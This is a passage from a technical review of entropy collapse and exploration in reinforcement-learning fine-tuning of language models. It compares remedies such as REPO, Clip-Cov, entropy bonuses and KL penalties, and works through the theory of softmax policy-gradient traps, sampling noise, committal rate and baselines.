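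| OPEFO, one update | 52.4 | 51.9 |

Cutting the updates from eight to one gained about 5 points, but entropy still collapsed. Balancing the entropy effects added about 2 more. The ablation table makes the balancing look more important than it is, because it lists one-update GRPO at 45.5, which is the eight-update score in the main results. Against the correct baseline of 50.1, a fixed λ does slightly worse (49.8), while applying λ only to the rises gains 0.7 points and applying it only to the falls gains 0.2. Xu and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on the benchmarks they report, which tends to inflate all of these scores.

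Petrenko and colleagues change the advantage itself. In REPO, short for Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization, each token's advantage becomes

A′ = A − βL,

where L is again the token's log-probability measured from its average at that prefix. Here β is the strength of entropy control, not the KL coefficient. Positive β favours unlikely tokens and always raises entropy relative to the unmodified update, to first order. In expectation this is the same as adding an entropy bonus, but it needs only the log-probability of the sampled token, whereas computing the bonus exactly takes the logits of the whole vocabulary.

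Holding entropy constant can greatly slow the growth of expected reward. Take the base policy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) over "yes", "yep" and "no", with only "yes" right. Under the natural gradient, entropy stays constant to first order when β is 0.63. The modified advantages are then +0.02 for "yes", −0.19 for "yep" and +0.25 for "no". The update now raises the probability of "no", a wrong answer, and expected reward grows at 0.014 instead of 0.21. A language model can more easily keep its average entropy steady, because it can lose entropy on the answer and gain it on the wording elsewhere in the response. Average entropy can therefore stay steady while entropy falls sharply at the few tokens that matter.

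REPO-R, the version that Petrenko and colleagues tested most, makes β proportional to the size of the advantage, β = ζ|A|. With ζ at its upper limit of 0.05, a token that is 4.5 nats less likely than average gets 1.23 times its usual reward or 0.78 times its usual penalty. Rewards and penalties for likely tokens barely change. A controller doubles ζ when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above, and it can flip the sign of ζ to push entropy down. REPO-R reduces penalties on rare tokens, much as Clip-Cov does, and also increases their rewards.

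The team trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks using simulated apps. Entropy fell by nearly 90% during GRPO training, while REPO-R kept it steady and scored higher. However, RLOO, a plain one-update method without entropy control, had the best AppWorld result, with 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one.

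Numerical precision also affects entropy. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format called BF16 before computing the ratio used for clipping. Petrenko and colleagues found that this rounding made tokens reach the upper clipping limit too often and the lower one too rarely, which tends to lower entropy. When they kept full precision for the ratio and switched training to another 16-bit format, FP16, entropy rose instead of collapsing under DAPO, a GRPO variant with a higher upper clipping limit. Some of the entropy collapse in earlier studies may therefore have come from rounding, which covariance formulas do not include.

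### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

A more traditional remedy adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the objective. Cui and colleagues found that this bonus had little effect on entropy at coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001, and that entropy exploded at 0.01. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than the baselines'. The safe range also depends on the setup. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a coefficient of 0.001 slowed the collapse, but 0.002 made entropy climb late in training.

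A rough calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. With free logits, the policy that maximises expected reward plus α times entropy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the chance of success after writing that token. Suppose there are 100,000 unsuitable tokens and each lowers the chance of success by 3 percentage points, because the model can usually recover from one stray word. The odds of writing any unsuitable token rather than the best one are then 100,000 × exp(−0.03/α). At α = 0.001 this is about one in 100 million. At α = 0.01 it is about 5,000 to one, so the optimal policy under that bonus writes mostly unsuitable tokens. Training takes time to reach that policy, since the vanilla gradient barely changes a rare token's logit at first. Xu and colleagues, who also used 0.01, saw entropy grow uncontrollably only after about 400 steps.

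Even a well-chosen entropy bonus has a different optimum from the tilted one that a KL penalty gives. If "yes" and "yep" are both right, the optimum for a bonus of α = 0.2 gives each of them a probability of about 0.498 and "no" about 0.003, whereas the KL penalty would keep the base model's ratio of 3.5 to 1 between "yes" and "yep". An entropy bonus therefore favours equal shares for all equally good answers, including any that the base model rarely gave for good reason, rather than restoring the base model's variety.

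Cui and colleagues found that the KL penalty, whose optimum has no excess concentration, kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. The lower accuracy isn't surprising in itself, because at any β above zero the tilted optimum still gives wrong answers some probability. Judging the penalty fairly would require comparing entropy at equal accuracy, for instance by running the penalised model longer with a smaller β.

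### Does lost entropy limit accuracy?

The main evidence for a limit is the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted, R = b − a·exp(H), in which accuracy R rises as entropy H falls. At zero entropy the curve reaches b − a, which they interpret as a ceiling on what training can achieve. For the Qwen2.5 family, a and b change smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so they suggest using small models to predict the ceiling of larger ones.

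The fitted relation between accuracy and entropy describes runs without entropy control well, but it fails when entropy is controlled. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level. Average accuracy rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, about the same as with plain GRPO, while entropy ended at 0.309 nats. A curve through the starting point and the end of the plain GRPO run has a ≈ 58 and b ≈ 104, and at 0.309 nats it gives an accuracy of about 25%, 20 points below the measured value. Cui and colleagues restrict their claim to runs without intervention and say that the relation may not be universal, so this result doesn't contradict their fit, but it does contradict the idea that raising accuracy requires giving up entropy.

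These mathematics runs give little support to the idea that keeping entropy high raises accuracy. In Jin and colleagues' results table, the trained models' final entropy varies by a factor of 17, while their average accuracy stays between 43.5 and 45.7. Across their runs, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024 and between −0.15 and 0.09 on the other four mathematics tests. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test outside the training domain, it was −0.89, so models with lower entropy tended to do better. Cui and colleagues themselves report no relation between accuracy and the entropy level their methods produced.

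The evidence is more favourable on tasks that the base model has not yet mastered. On AppWorld, Petrenko and colleagues found that a checkpoint's accuracy rose with the total entropy the model had kept over training up to that point. The relation was weaker on AIME, perhaps because the developers of Qwen3 had already trained it heavily on such problems. Petrenko and colleagues also tested how well models learned a second task, where loss of entropy should matter most. They trained Qwen3-8B on one of the two tasks, then continued training each method's best checkpoint on the other, with three random seeds. The model first trained with GRPO learned the second task much less well than those trained with DAPO or REPO-R. These models differ in more than their entropy, however. Raising the GRPO model's sampling temperature before the second stage would change its entropy directly and show how much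 of the gap entropy explains.

### Do the remedies bring back lost answers?

Pass@64 is the closest available measure, since a model that has dropped a solution can no longer find it by trying again. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, GRPO with four updates lowered Pass@64 from the base model's 95.6% to 90.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 60.3% to 55.5% on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. Clip-Cov restored both scores, to 95.8% and 62.5%. KL-Cov restored the Minerva score and recovered part of the loss on MATH500.

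GRPO with one update per batch did as well without treating any tokens specially, reaching 96.8% and 64.3%. Clip-Cov didn't help outside mathematics. On IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, Pass@64 fell from 80.5% to 70.4% under GRPO and to 69.1% under Clip-Cov.

Xu and colleagues found no such recovery on AIME 2024, where pass@64 was 65.6% for GRPO, 64.7% for Clip-Cov, 65.5% for KL-Cov and 68.4% for OPEFO. These numbers may not be fully reliable, because the entropy-bonus run scored 46.9% with 8 attempts and 43.9% with 16, and extra attempts cannot lower a true pass rate. Jin and colleagues reported Clip-Cov ahead on the same test, 70.0% to 63.3%, a difference of two problems.

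Restoring entropy does restore variety in wording. When Jin and colleagues varied the strength of the entropy bonus, the share of distinct word sequences in the model's responses rose and fell with its entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. But neither variety in wording nor Pass@64 measures how a model divides its probability among different correct answers. In the example from the first section, the trained policy (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and the tilted optimum (0.77, 0.22, 0.01) would both have a Pass@64 of almost 100%.

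## Why is a nearly deterministic policy so slow to change?

The remedies in the last section mostly act while a policy still spreads its probability over several actions. Once one action has nearly all the probability, the vanilla policy gradient can take a very long time to move the policy away from it, even when another action has a higher reward. Theorists call such a policy a *corner*. The possible distributions over three actions form a triangle, and at each corner one action has probability 1.

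### How the trap works

Take two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, and let x be the probability of the better one. Each logit moves at a rate equal to its action's probability times its advantage, so

d/dt log( x/(1 − x) ) = 2Δ x(1 − x).

When the better action's probability x is small, neither logit moves much, because each logit's gradient is its action's probability times its advantage. The better action's probability is tiny, and the worse action's advantage is almost zero because the policy's average reward is nearly equal to that action's reward. The better action needs about 1/(2Δx) units of time to reach a probability of one half, where Δ is the reward gap. With Δ = 0.1 and x = 0.001, that is about 5,000 units, or 12,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.4.

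Adding a third action that is worse than both can make the best action fall further behind the second. Suppose the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and the policy is (0.001, 0.989, 0.010). The third action pulls the average reward down to 0.892, which gives the second action a small positive advantage of 0.008. Because the second action's probability is near 1, its logit rises at a rate of 0.0078. The best action has a larger advantage of 0.108, but its logit rises at a rate of only 0.00011 because its probability is 0.001. The second action's lead therefore grows. Mei and Osband call this mechanism self-trapping.

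Near this corner the balance has a simple form:

d/dt log( π(1)/π(2) ) ≈ 0.2 π(1) − 0.8 π(3).

The first term is the two-action rate, 2Δ times the best action's probability. The second is the boost that the dominant action gets from the presence of a worse action. In this example, the best action becomes more probable only if π(1)/π(3) is at least 4. For general rewards r(1) > r(2) > r(3), Mei and colleagues give the threshold as (r(2) − r(3)) / (2(r(1) − r(2))), so it rises as r(1) and r(2) get closer.

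Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on these three rewards with a learning rate of 0.4, starting from two similar policies. The run from (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) came close to the optimum within 100 steps, while the run from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) took more than 7,000. The fast run starts with π(1)/π(3) far below 4, so the ratio test is sufficient but not necessary away from the corner. In general, the best action outpaces the second when 0.9 π(1)/π(2) + 0.2 π(1)/π(3) exceeds 0.8. In the fast run, the first term alone exceeds 0.8.

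The slow run can be traced by hand using the reciprocal coordinates v(a) = exp(−z(a)) introduced earlier. The difference between two actions' coordinates changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards, so 8v(1) − 9v(2) + v(3) stays constant. The sum of the logits is also constant, so the product of the three coordinates is fixed, and these two constraints determine the whole path. The second action overtakes the third early, has about 90% of the probability by step 70, and peaks at 99.5%. The best action's probability falls from 1% to a low of about 0.38% near step 2,000. At that point it is four times as likely as the third action, but it does not become as likely as the second until about step 7,600.

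The same calculation gives an estimate of the escape time from any corner with one better and one worse alternative. If the better action has probability x and the worse one y, both small, then

time to draw level ≈ 1/(2Δx) + Δ′y/(6Δ²x²),

where Δ is the reward gap between the best action and the dominant one, and Δ′ is the gap between the dominant action and the worse one. This isn't a published theorem, and it assumes free logits and exact gradients. For the policy (0.001, 0.989, 0.010), the two terms are 5,000 and 133,000. A bad action that the model picks 1% of the time makes the escape about 28 times slower, and the best action's probability drops to about 0.00008 along the way.

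The second term grows with the square of 1/Δ, which explains a result from Mei and Osband. They used rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, started near the second action's corner, and found that the escape time grew faster than linearly in 1/Δ. They describe the starting policy as roughly (0.01, 0.94, 0.05), but the logits they print, −1, 5 and 1, give (0.002, 0.980, 0.018). From those logits, escape takes about 1,400 units at Δ = 0.5 and about 4.9 million at Δ = 0.01. Mei and Osband call the trend consistent with an exponential lower bound from earlier work, but the growth here is only quadratic, and that bound concerns problems with many states.

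### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The convergence result of Agarwal and colleagues mentioned earlier guarantees that a policy in the trap eventually gets out if gradients are exact, steps are small, and training can start from every state. It gives no rate, and they conjecture that the time to converge grows exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

Mei and colleagues supply a rate. In a one-state problem with rewards between 0 and 1, a single best action and a learning rate of 0.4, the gap between the best reward and the policy's expected reward after t steps is at most

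5/(c² t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in the run. They also prove that no faster rate is possible: for large t the gap is at least Δ²/(6t).

The slowdown enters the bound through the constant c. In the slow run above, c is about 0.0038, so the bound is about 346,000/t. It guarantees a gap below 0.05 only after nearly seven million steps, although the run gets there near step 7,600. From a uniform start, the best action's probability never falls, so c is at least 1/K for K actions. With three actions, the bound becomes 45/t, which guarantees a gap of 0.05 within 900 steps.

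A uniform start gives no such protection once there are many states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, study problems in which a reward k steps in the future counts for γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1. The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead still matter. For any γ above 0.96, any small enough step size η and any sufficiently large number of states |S|, they construct a problem with at most three actions per state on which exact gradient ascent needs at least

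(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average gap below 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that they don't compute. The number of states appears with an exponent that is itself exponential in the horizon. The starting policy is uniform and so is the distribution over starting states, so neither a bad initial policy nor a lack of coverage is to blame.

The construction is a chain of states. In each one the policy can stop for a reward of about 0.5, or take the best action, which gives no immediate reward but is worth nearly 1 if the policy also acts well further along the chain. At first it doesn't, so the best action looks like the worst one, and its probability falls until the policy has learned the state two places earlier in the chain. The longer that takes, the closer the probability gets to zero. Li and colleagues show that the time to learn a state grows at least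 like the time for the state two places earlier raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

This is compatible with the 1/t rate, which means that for any one problem the gap eventually shrinks like a constant over t. Li and colleagues show how large that constant can become across a family of problems, since in their chain the best action's probability, and with it c, falls to extremely small values. The one-state result for uniform starts doesn't contradict this either, because with one state the best action has a positive advantage from the first step, while in the chain its advantage starts out negative and becomes positive only after the policy has improved in other states.

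Li and colleagues prove that learning is slow on some problems, but their result gives little indication of how common those problems are. Their proof also assumes a constant learning rate, and they suggest that adaptive learning rates might speed up learning.

### Ways out of the corner

Under the natural policy gradient, the log-ratio between the best action and the dominant one grows at a rate of Δ even in a corner, so from (0.001, 0.989, 0.010) the best action becomes as likely as the dominant one after log(989)/0.1 ≈ 69 units of time. Agarwal and colleagues prove that in problems with many states, this method comes within ε of the optimal reward after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, whatever the number of states or actions. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.07, that is about 286,000 steps. However, estimating this update from samples introduces noise.

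A second approach replaces the softmax. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, prove that maximising any expected reward through a softmax must be sensitive to the starting point, a problem they call the "softmax gravity well". Their *escort transform* computes probabilities as

π(a) = |θ(a)|ᵖ / Σ |θ(b)|ᵖ,

where θ(a) is a free parameter for each action and p is at least 1, usually 2. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, give the gradient, which carries a factor of π(a) to the power 1 − 1/p instead of π(a). With p = 2, an action with probability 0.0001 gets a factor of 0.01. According to *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), the escort transform has a guaranteed fast escape from corners, but at large p it behaves much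 like the softmax.

The case p = 2 turns out to be familiar. If the squares of the parameters sum to 1, then θ(a) = √π(a), up to sign, and gradient ascent moves each θ(a) at a rate of 2θ(a)A(a). Since π(a) is the square of θ(a), it follows that

dπ(a)/dt = 4 π(a) A(a),

which is the replicator equation at four times the speed. With exact gradients, then, the escort transform with p = 2 follows the natural gradient's path. Laroche and Tachet des Combes still rate its gravity well as "weak" rather than absent. Their test asks whether the best action gains the most probability at each step, and under the replicator equation a likelier action with a smaller advantage can gain more probability for a while, even as the best action closes the gap in relative terms.

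Mei and Osband keep the softmax and change the update. Their *Delightful Policy Gradient* multiplies each action's term in the policy gradient by a gate

w(a) = σ( A(a) · (−log π(a)) / τ ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and τ is a temperature. The gate is close to 1 for a rare action with a high advantage and close to 0 for a rare action with a very negative one. For an action with probability near 1 it is about one half. As τ goes to 0 the gate removes every action with a negative advantage, and with them the penalties that push the dominant action up.

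The table below compares the methods on the running example, starting from (0.001, 0.989, 0.010). The gate row uses the limit τ → 0, and its time is a rough estimate.

| Update | Initial growth of log(π(1)/π(2)) | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | −0.0077 | about 140,000 |
| Delightful gate, τ → 0 | +0.00012 | about 6,000 |
| Natural | +0.1 | 69 |
| Escort, p = 2 | +0.4 | 17 |

The units of time aren't strictly comparable, because a natural-gradient step moves the logits further. A different learning rate would rescale the times in each row without changing how they depend on the best action's probability.

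The gate stops the retreat, but progress is still slow because the best action's logit still moves in proportion to its own probability. With two actions the gate hardly helps at all, and the escape still takes about 1/(2Δx). This bears on how to read the main theorem. Mei and Osband describe the escape time in the τ → 0 limit as logarithmic in the initial ratio π(j)/π(1), where j is the dominant action. The full bound is

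( 4K / (Δε₀) ) · log( π(j)/π(1) ),

where K is the number of actions and ε₀ is the probability that the policy initially gives to everything except the dominant action. The theorem also requires π(1) to be at least ε₀/K. Together these make the bound grow at least as fast as 1/π(1), times a logarithm. The gate removes the 1/x² term in the escape-time formula above, which is a large gain when bad actions are present, but a policy that is ten times deeper in the corner still needs at least ten times as long.

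With the gate at a temperature of 1, the setting in the paper's experiments, the log-ratio in the example still falls, but at a rate of 0.0001, about 77 times more slowly than under the vanilla gradient. The paper's theorem doesn't cover this example because π(1) is below ε₀/K.

Mei and Osband also show how the gate can fail when states share parameters. In their counterexample, two states are equally likely, and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in both. Action 1 earns 10 in the first state and −100 in the second, and the alternative earns 0 in both. The best policy never chooses action 1, and the vanilla gradient leads to it. With the gate at τ → 0, the penalty for action 1 in the second state disappears. The only update left in that state comes from choosing the alternative, and it weakens as p shrinks because the policy already avoids action 1. The policy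 settles at p = 1/11, with an expected reward of −4.1 instead of 0. At τ = 1, p settles near 0.116.

Their neural-network experiment turned out better. They first trained a small network to give one fixed wrong digit for every image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for between 1 and 10,000 steps. They then trained it with a reward of 1 for naming the right digit. After 10,000 steps of this recovery training, the gated method's error was about the same however long the wrong training had lasted, while the plain policy gradient's error rose steadily with the length of the wrong training. Each setting had 100 runs, which makes the difference convincing for this network. The result also shows that shared weights and the Adam optimiser, which rescales small gradients, were not enough to free the plain policy gradient from a deep corner.

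Regularisation can also help the policy leave a corner, by changing the objective. Mei and colleagues prove that with an entropy bonus the policy approaches the optimum of the new objective exponentially fast. In their proof, the lower bound on progress per step shrinks with the probability of the least likely action, so the guarantee is weakest in a corner. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a stronger penalty, based on the average log-probability of all actions. This penalty grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. It gives a convergence guarantee that is polynomial in the number of states and actions, but it also pulls the policy towards uniform.

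### Reversing what training has learned

A policy can also become nearly deterministic for good reasons and need to change later, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards. In a problem with two actions, Laroche and Tachet des Combes apply n updates that favour the first action, swap the rewards, and count the updates needed to return to the initial policy. With very small steps, the softmax policy gradient would need exactly n, since swapping the rewards reverses its direction along the same path. Finite steps make the count slightly larger than n, because the return starts where the gradient is smallest.

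Laroche and Tachet des Combes propose a *cross-entropy update*, which treats the currently best action as the correct label and raises its log-probability, as in ordinary supervised training. This gradient is large when the policy is confidently wrong. At a learning rate of 1, undoing 1,000 updates takes more than 1,000 policy-gradient steps but at most nine cross-entropy steps. However, the method requires knowing which action is best, and they list it as incompatible with updates from sampled actions, which is how language models train.

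### Corners in a language model

A language model has a separate next-token distribution for each prefix. The low entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training suggests that many of these distributions start out nearly deterministic. This is usually harmless because the dominant token is a sensible one.

How bad a wrong corner is depends on the type of reward. Suppose the next token decides the answer and the checker gives 1 or 0. If the dominant token is wrong, no token is worse, so the second term of the escape formula vanishes and the first has its largest possible gap, Δ = 1. A right answer with probability x = 0.001 then needs about 500 units of time to reach one half. With very large groups of responses, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cuts this to about 32 units, because the time grows with 1/√x instead of 1/x. But real groups are small, and most would contain no right answer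 to learn from.

Earlier tokens are more exposed to the trap. Their value is the probability that the model goes on to a right answer, which can be anything between 0 and 1, so a mediocre token can dominate while a better one and many worse ones share the remaining probability. The trap is worse than in the three-action example when the bad probability is spread over many tokens. Each bad token's logit falls in proportion to its own small probability, so together they disappear more slowly and keep raising the dominant token's probability. While the trap lasts, the best action's probability falls roughly as 1/√t with one bad action and almost as 1/t with very many.

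The value of an early token also changes during training, as it does in the chain of Li and colleagues. For example, a model might open 90% of its solutions with a familiar method that succeeds 60% of the time. It opens 5% with an unfamiliar method that succeeds half the time now but would reach 90% with practice, and the other 5% with openings that succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 57%, so the unfamiliar method has a negative advantage and its probability falls. The model then reaches the method's later steps less often and gets less practice at them. The exponential bound doesn't apply to such a model, because the chain was built for the proof and each of its states has separate parameters, and because a pretrained model starts with some skill at most methods.

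Shared weights could help or hurt. If the model learns after one prefix that a certain token is useful, the same weight change can raise that token's logit after other prefixes where it is rare, and this increase isn't scaled down by the token's tiny probability there. Petrenko and colleagues' inner products of score vectors measure this kind of transfer. The transfer can just as easily raise the logit of a token that is harmful after other prefixes. The MNIST result shows that sharing doesn't reliably move a policy out of a corner, but that network had two hidden layers and a deliberately corrupted start, so the result is weak evidence about how strong the effect is in a transformer.

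Clip-Cov resembles a crude version of the gate, since both mostly suppress penalties on unlikely tokens. If those penalties also raise the probability of dominant tokens in a language model, part of Clip-Cov's effect on entropy could come from weakening the trap. Checking this would require tracking the probability of better but rare tokens at fixed prefixes, because average entropy doesn't measure it.

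When the dominant answer and the rare one are both correct, Δ is zero and the reward never pushes the policy back towards the rare one. A KL penalty does push it back, but in the vanilla gradient this push is multiplied by the same probability factor, so it is also weak near a corner.

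## What changes when the gradient is estimated from samples?

The corner results in the last section assume an exact gradient, which averages over every action the model could take. A training run samples only a few responses per prompt. The sampled updates point in the right direction on average, but a single run depends on its particular samples and can end up at a different policy than the exact gradient would reach.

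### Answers that no response in the group gives

If the right answer to a prompt has probability 0.001, a group of 8 sampled responses misses it with probability 0.999⁸, or 99.2%. A group of 64 still misses it with probability 0.999⁶⁴, or 93.8%.

| Probability of the answer | Missing from 8 responses | Missing from 16 | Missing from 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
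| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |

For one-token answers and free logits, a GRPO step changes the logit of answer a by

Δz(a) = (η/N) Σ Âi (1[ai = a] − π(a)),

where N is the group size and 1[ai = a] is 1 if response i gave answer a and 0 otherwise. The group's advantages sum to zero, so the π(a) terms cancel. What remains is η/N times the total advantage of the responses that gave answer a. If no response gave it, its logit does not move, however good the answer is.

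An answer that doesn't appear in the sampled group can still lose probability, even though its logit doesn't change. In the 3 + 4 example, "7" has probability 0.6, "seven" 0.1 and "8" 0.3. If a group contains five "7"s and three "8"s, the logit of "7" rises by 0.48η and that of "8" falls by the same amount. The softmax then lowers the probability of "seven", which is also correct, by about 0.015η.

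When a correct answer with probability 0.001 is the only correct one in a group of eight responses, its advantage is 2.65 and its logit rises by 0.33η. This happens in about 0.8% of groups, so the average rise is 0.0026η per group. The exact vanilla gradient would give 0.001η, and GRPO with a very large group would give 0.032η. Small groups therefore lose most of the speedup that dividing by the standard deviation could give. A run that uses the prompt ten times, with eight responses each time, has a 92% chance of never drawing the answer.

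In long responses, most prefixes after the first few tokens occur in only one response of the group, so the model samples only one token there. The advantages at that prefix no longer sum to zero, and if the response was right, the update lowers the logits of all the other tokens.

A group whose responses all earn the same reward contributes no reward-driven update, as the first section explained. If a policy is right 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of 8 are all right. Once it is always right, every group has equal rewards, so the reward can't restore a right answer that training has made rare. Only a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or a side effect of training on other prompts can still change the probabilities. Groups that are all wrong also contribute no reward-driven update, so they don't penalise even the dominant wrong answer. If the right answer has probability 0.001, this happens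 in over 99% of groups of 8.

### Random drift between equally good actions

Suppose the model writes either "So" or "Thus" at some prefix, and half of its solutions are correct whichever word it writes. Both words have a true advantage of zero, so the exact gradient does not change the ratio of their probabilities. GRPO, however, gives every token the advantage of its whole response, which is +1 or −1 when half the responses in the group are correct.

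Let p be the probability of "So" and η the step size for one response. If the model writes "So", the log-ratio of "So" to "Thus" changes by +2η(1 − p) after a right answer and −2η(1 − p) after a wrong one. If it writes "Thus", the change is −2ηp after a right answer and +2ηp after a wrong one. These changes average to zero, but their mean square is 4η²p(1 − p).

With p = 0.5 and η = 0.1, all four cases move the log-ratio by 0.1 in one direction or the other. The probabilities become 0.525 and 0.475, and entropy falls by 0.00125 nats in each case. The first-order covariance formula gives zero change here, as it does at any even split.

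For other values of p, the average entropy change per update is, to second order,

−2η²p²(1 − p)² × [1 − (2p − 1) log(p/(1 − p))].

The 1 in the brackets comes from the concavity of entropy as a function of probability. A shift towards an even split raises entropy by less than an equal shift away from it lowers entropy, so random shifts lower entropy on average. The other term has the opposite effect, because a random change in the log-ratio moves the probability further if it is towards an even split than if it is away from one. At p = 0.7 the expected change in entropy is −0.058η². Above p ≈ 0.82 it is positive, so a policy that strongly favours one action at first gains a little entropy on average.

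Expected entropy still goes to zero in the long run. The steps shrink near a corner, so the policy lingers there. Neither word wins for good, since the log-ratio keeps crossing back, but the stays near each corner get longer. For small steps, the average number of updates before either word first leads by a log-ratio of L is

(L²/2 + cosh L − 1)/η²,

starting from an even split. With η = 0.1, that is about 600 updates to reach 90/10 and 5,900 to reach 99/1. With η = 0.01, both numbers are 100 times larger.

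The drift stops when rewards stop varying. At 99% accuracy, only about 8% of groups of 8 contain both right and wrong answers, so the drift is about 13 times slower than when nearly all groups do. A method that doesn't subtract an average reward would give every right response an advantage of 1, and the drift would continue at full strength even at 100% accuracy. This could explain the continuing loss of variety in the path-finding experiments described earlier. Shared weights probably weaken the drift, because one update pools the noise from many prefixes.

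Between two right answers to the same prompt, random drift also interacts with the vanilla gradient's preference for likely actions. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, replaces the sequence of updates with a continuous random process. He studies *bandits*, problems with a single state in which each action, or arm, pays a random reward. If two actions are equally good and their rewards have variance 1, his equation for the log-ratio Z becomes

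dZ = η(π(1) − π(2)) A dt + η √( π(1) + π(2) − (π(1) − π(2))² ) dW,

where A is their shared advantage and dW is the random increment of a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The first term is the amplification derived earlier from exact gradients. It is zero at an exact tie, but the second term breaks the tie and the first then widens the gap.

The effect of sampling noise depends on the step size. Suppose two right answers each have probability 0.35 and a wrong one has 0.30. Exact gradients would keep the two right answers equally likely. With GRPO groups of 8, free logits and η = 0.1, a small-noise calculation gives their log-ratio a standard deviation of about 0.27 by the time the policy is 99% right, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. Most of this modest imbalance comes from small early leads that the gradient then magnifies.

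Lattimore's lower bound covers a more extreme case, in which two actions are nearly equally good, with a reward gap of Δ, and many others are much worse. As the bad actions disappear, policy gradient effectively settles on one of the top two at random. Unless the step size is at most of order Δ², the chance of settling on the slightly worse one is high enough that the run keeps losing reward at a constant rate for a very long time. The proof needs a number of actions that grows with the logarithm of the run's length, and Lattimore believes that the result fails for three actions.

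### The committal rate

The exact natural gradient leaves corners quickly, but the sampled version can lock onto a wrong action forever, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. The sampled update uses only one reward, so it raises the logit of the drawn action by ηr/π(a) and leaves the other logits unchanged. Dividing by π(a) makes the estimate unbiased.

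Take two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, an even start and η = 1. If the first draw is the worse action, its logit rises by 1 and its probability goes from 0.50 to 0.73. A second such draw takes it to 0.84 and a third to 0.91. The chance that every draw for ever after is also the worse action is

0.50 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 × … ≈ 0.24.

About a quarter of runs therefore never try the better action. Reducing η to 0.1 lowers this chance to less than one in 100,000, but it never reaches zero.

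The *committal rate* measures this tendency. If an algorithm draws the same action a at every step, its committal rate on a is the largest α for which t^α × (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded, or infinity if there is no largest α. Under the sampled natural gradient, 1 − π_t(a) shrinks exponentially, so the rate is infinite. Under the sampled vanilla gradient, it shrinks like 1/(2ηrt) in the two-action example, so the rate is 1.

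Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can reach the best policy with probability 1 only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every suboptimal action. The probability of drawing action a at every step is the product of the probabilities π_t(a), which is positive only if the gaps 1 − π_t(a) have a finite sum. Under the vanilla gradient the gap shrinks like 1/t, so the sum is infinite and the algorithm must eventually draw another action.

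A low committal rate does not guarantee learning, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of zero. Also, an algorithm that commits to good and bad actions at the same rate cannot both reach the optimum with probability 1 and converge faster than 1/t. Mei and colleagues suggest running several copies of a fast algorithm and keeping the best. If each copy independently fails 22% of the time, five copies all fail only 0.05% of the time.

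The theory has also been used to explain why popular methods such as PPO, which clips its updates much as GRPO does, give different results with different random seeds. That explanation depends on treating these methods as approximations of the natural gradient, and the proofs assume free logits and rewards without noise.

### What the baseline changes

The example above uses raw rewards, so sampling an action always raises its probability, even if the action is poor. Most methods subtract a *baseline* b, such as the average reward, from the reward. Sampling an action then raises its probability only if its reward exceeds b. The baseline doesn't change the average update, and textbooks usually justify it as a way to reduce variance.

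Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that a baseline affects learning through more than its effect on variance. They ran the sampled natural gradient on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from probabilities of about 0.006, 0.118 and 0.876. They compared the minimum-variance baseline with baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which have the same variance as each other. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but with the lower one the policy quickly became nearly deterministic, and some runs ended on the action worth 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended there, while every run reached the best action when the baseline was the policy's average reward, the usual choice.

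Chung and colleagues call the behaviour under low baselines *committal*, because drawing an action makes the policy more likely to draw it again. In a simpler two-action test with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, they made 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that ended on the wrong action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. In this test, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 removes the danger of settling on the wrong action, because drawing that action then lowers its probability.

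*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the sampled natural gradient converges to the best policy at a rate of 1/t when the baseline is the policy's true average reward and the step size shrinks carefully. The baseline helps because a dominant action's reward is close to the average, so drawing that action again barely changes the policy. Lower variance can't be the reason, since the variance of the update is unbounded with or without the baseline.

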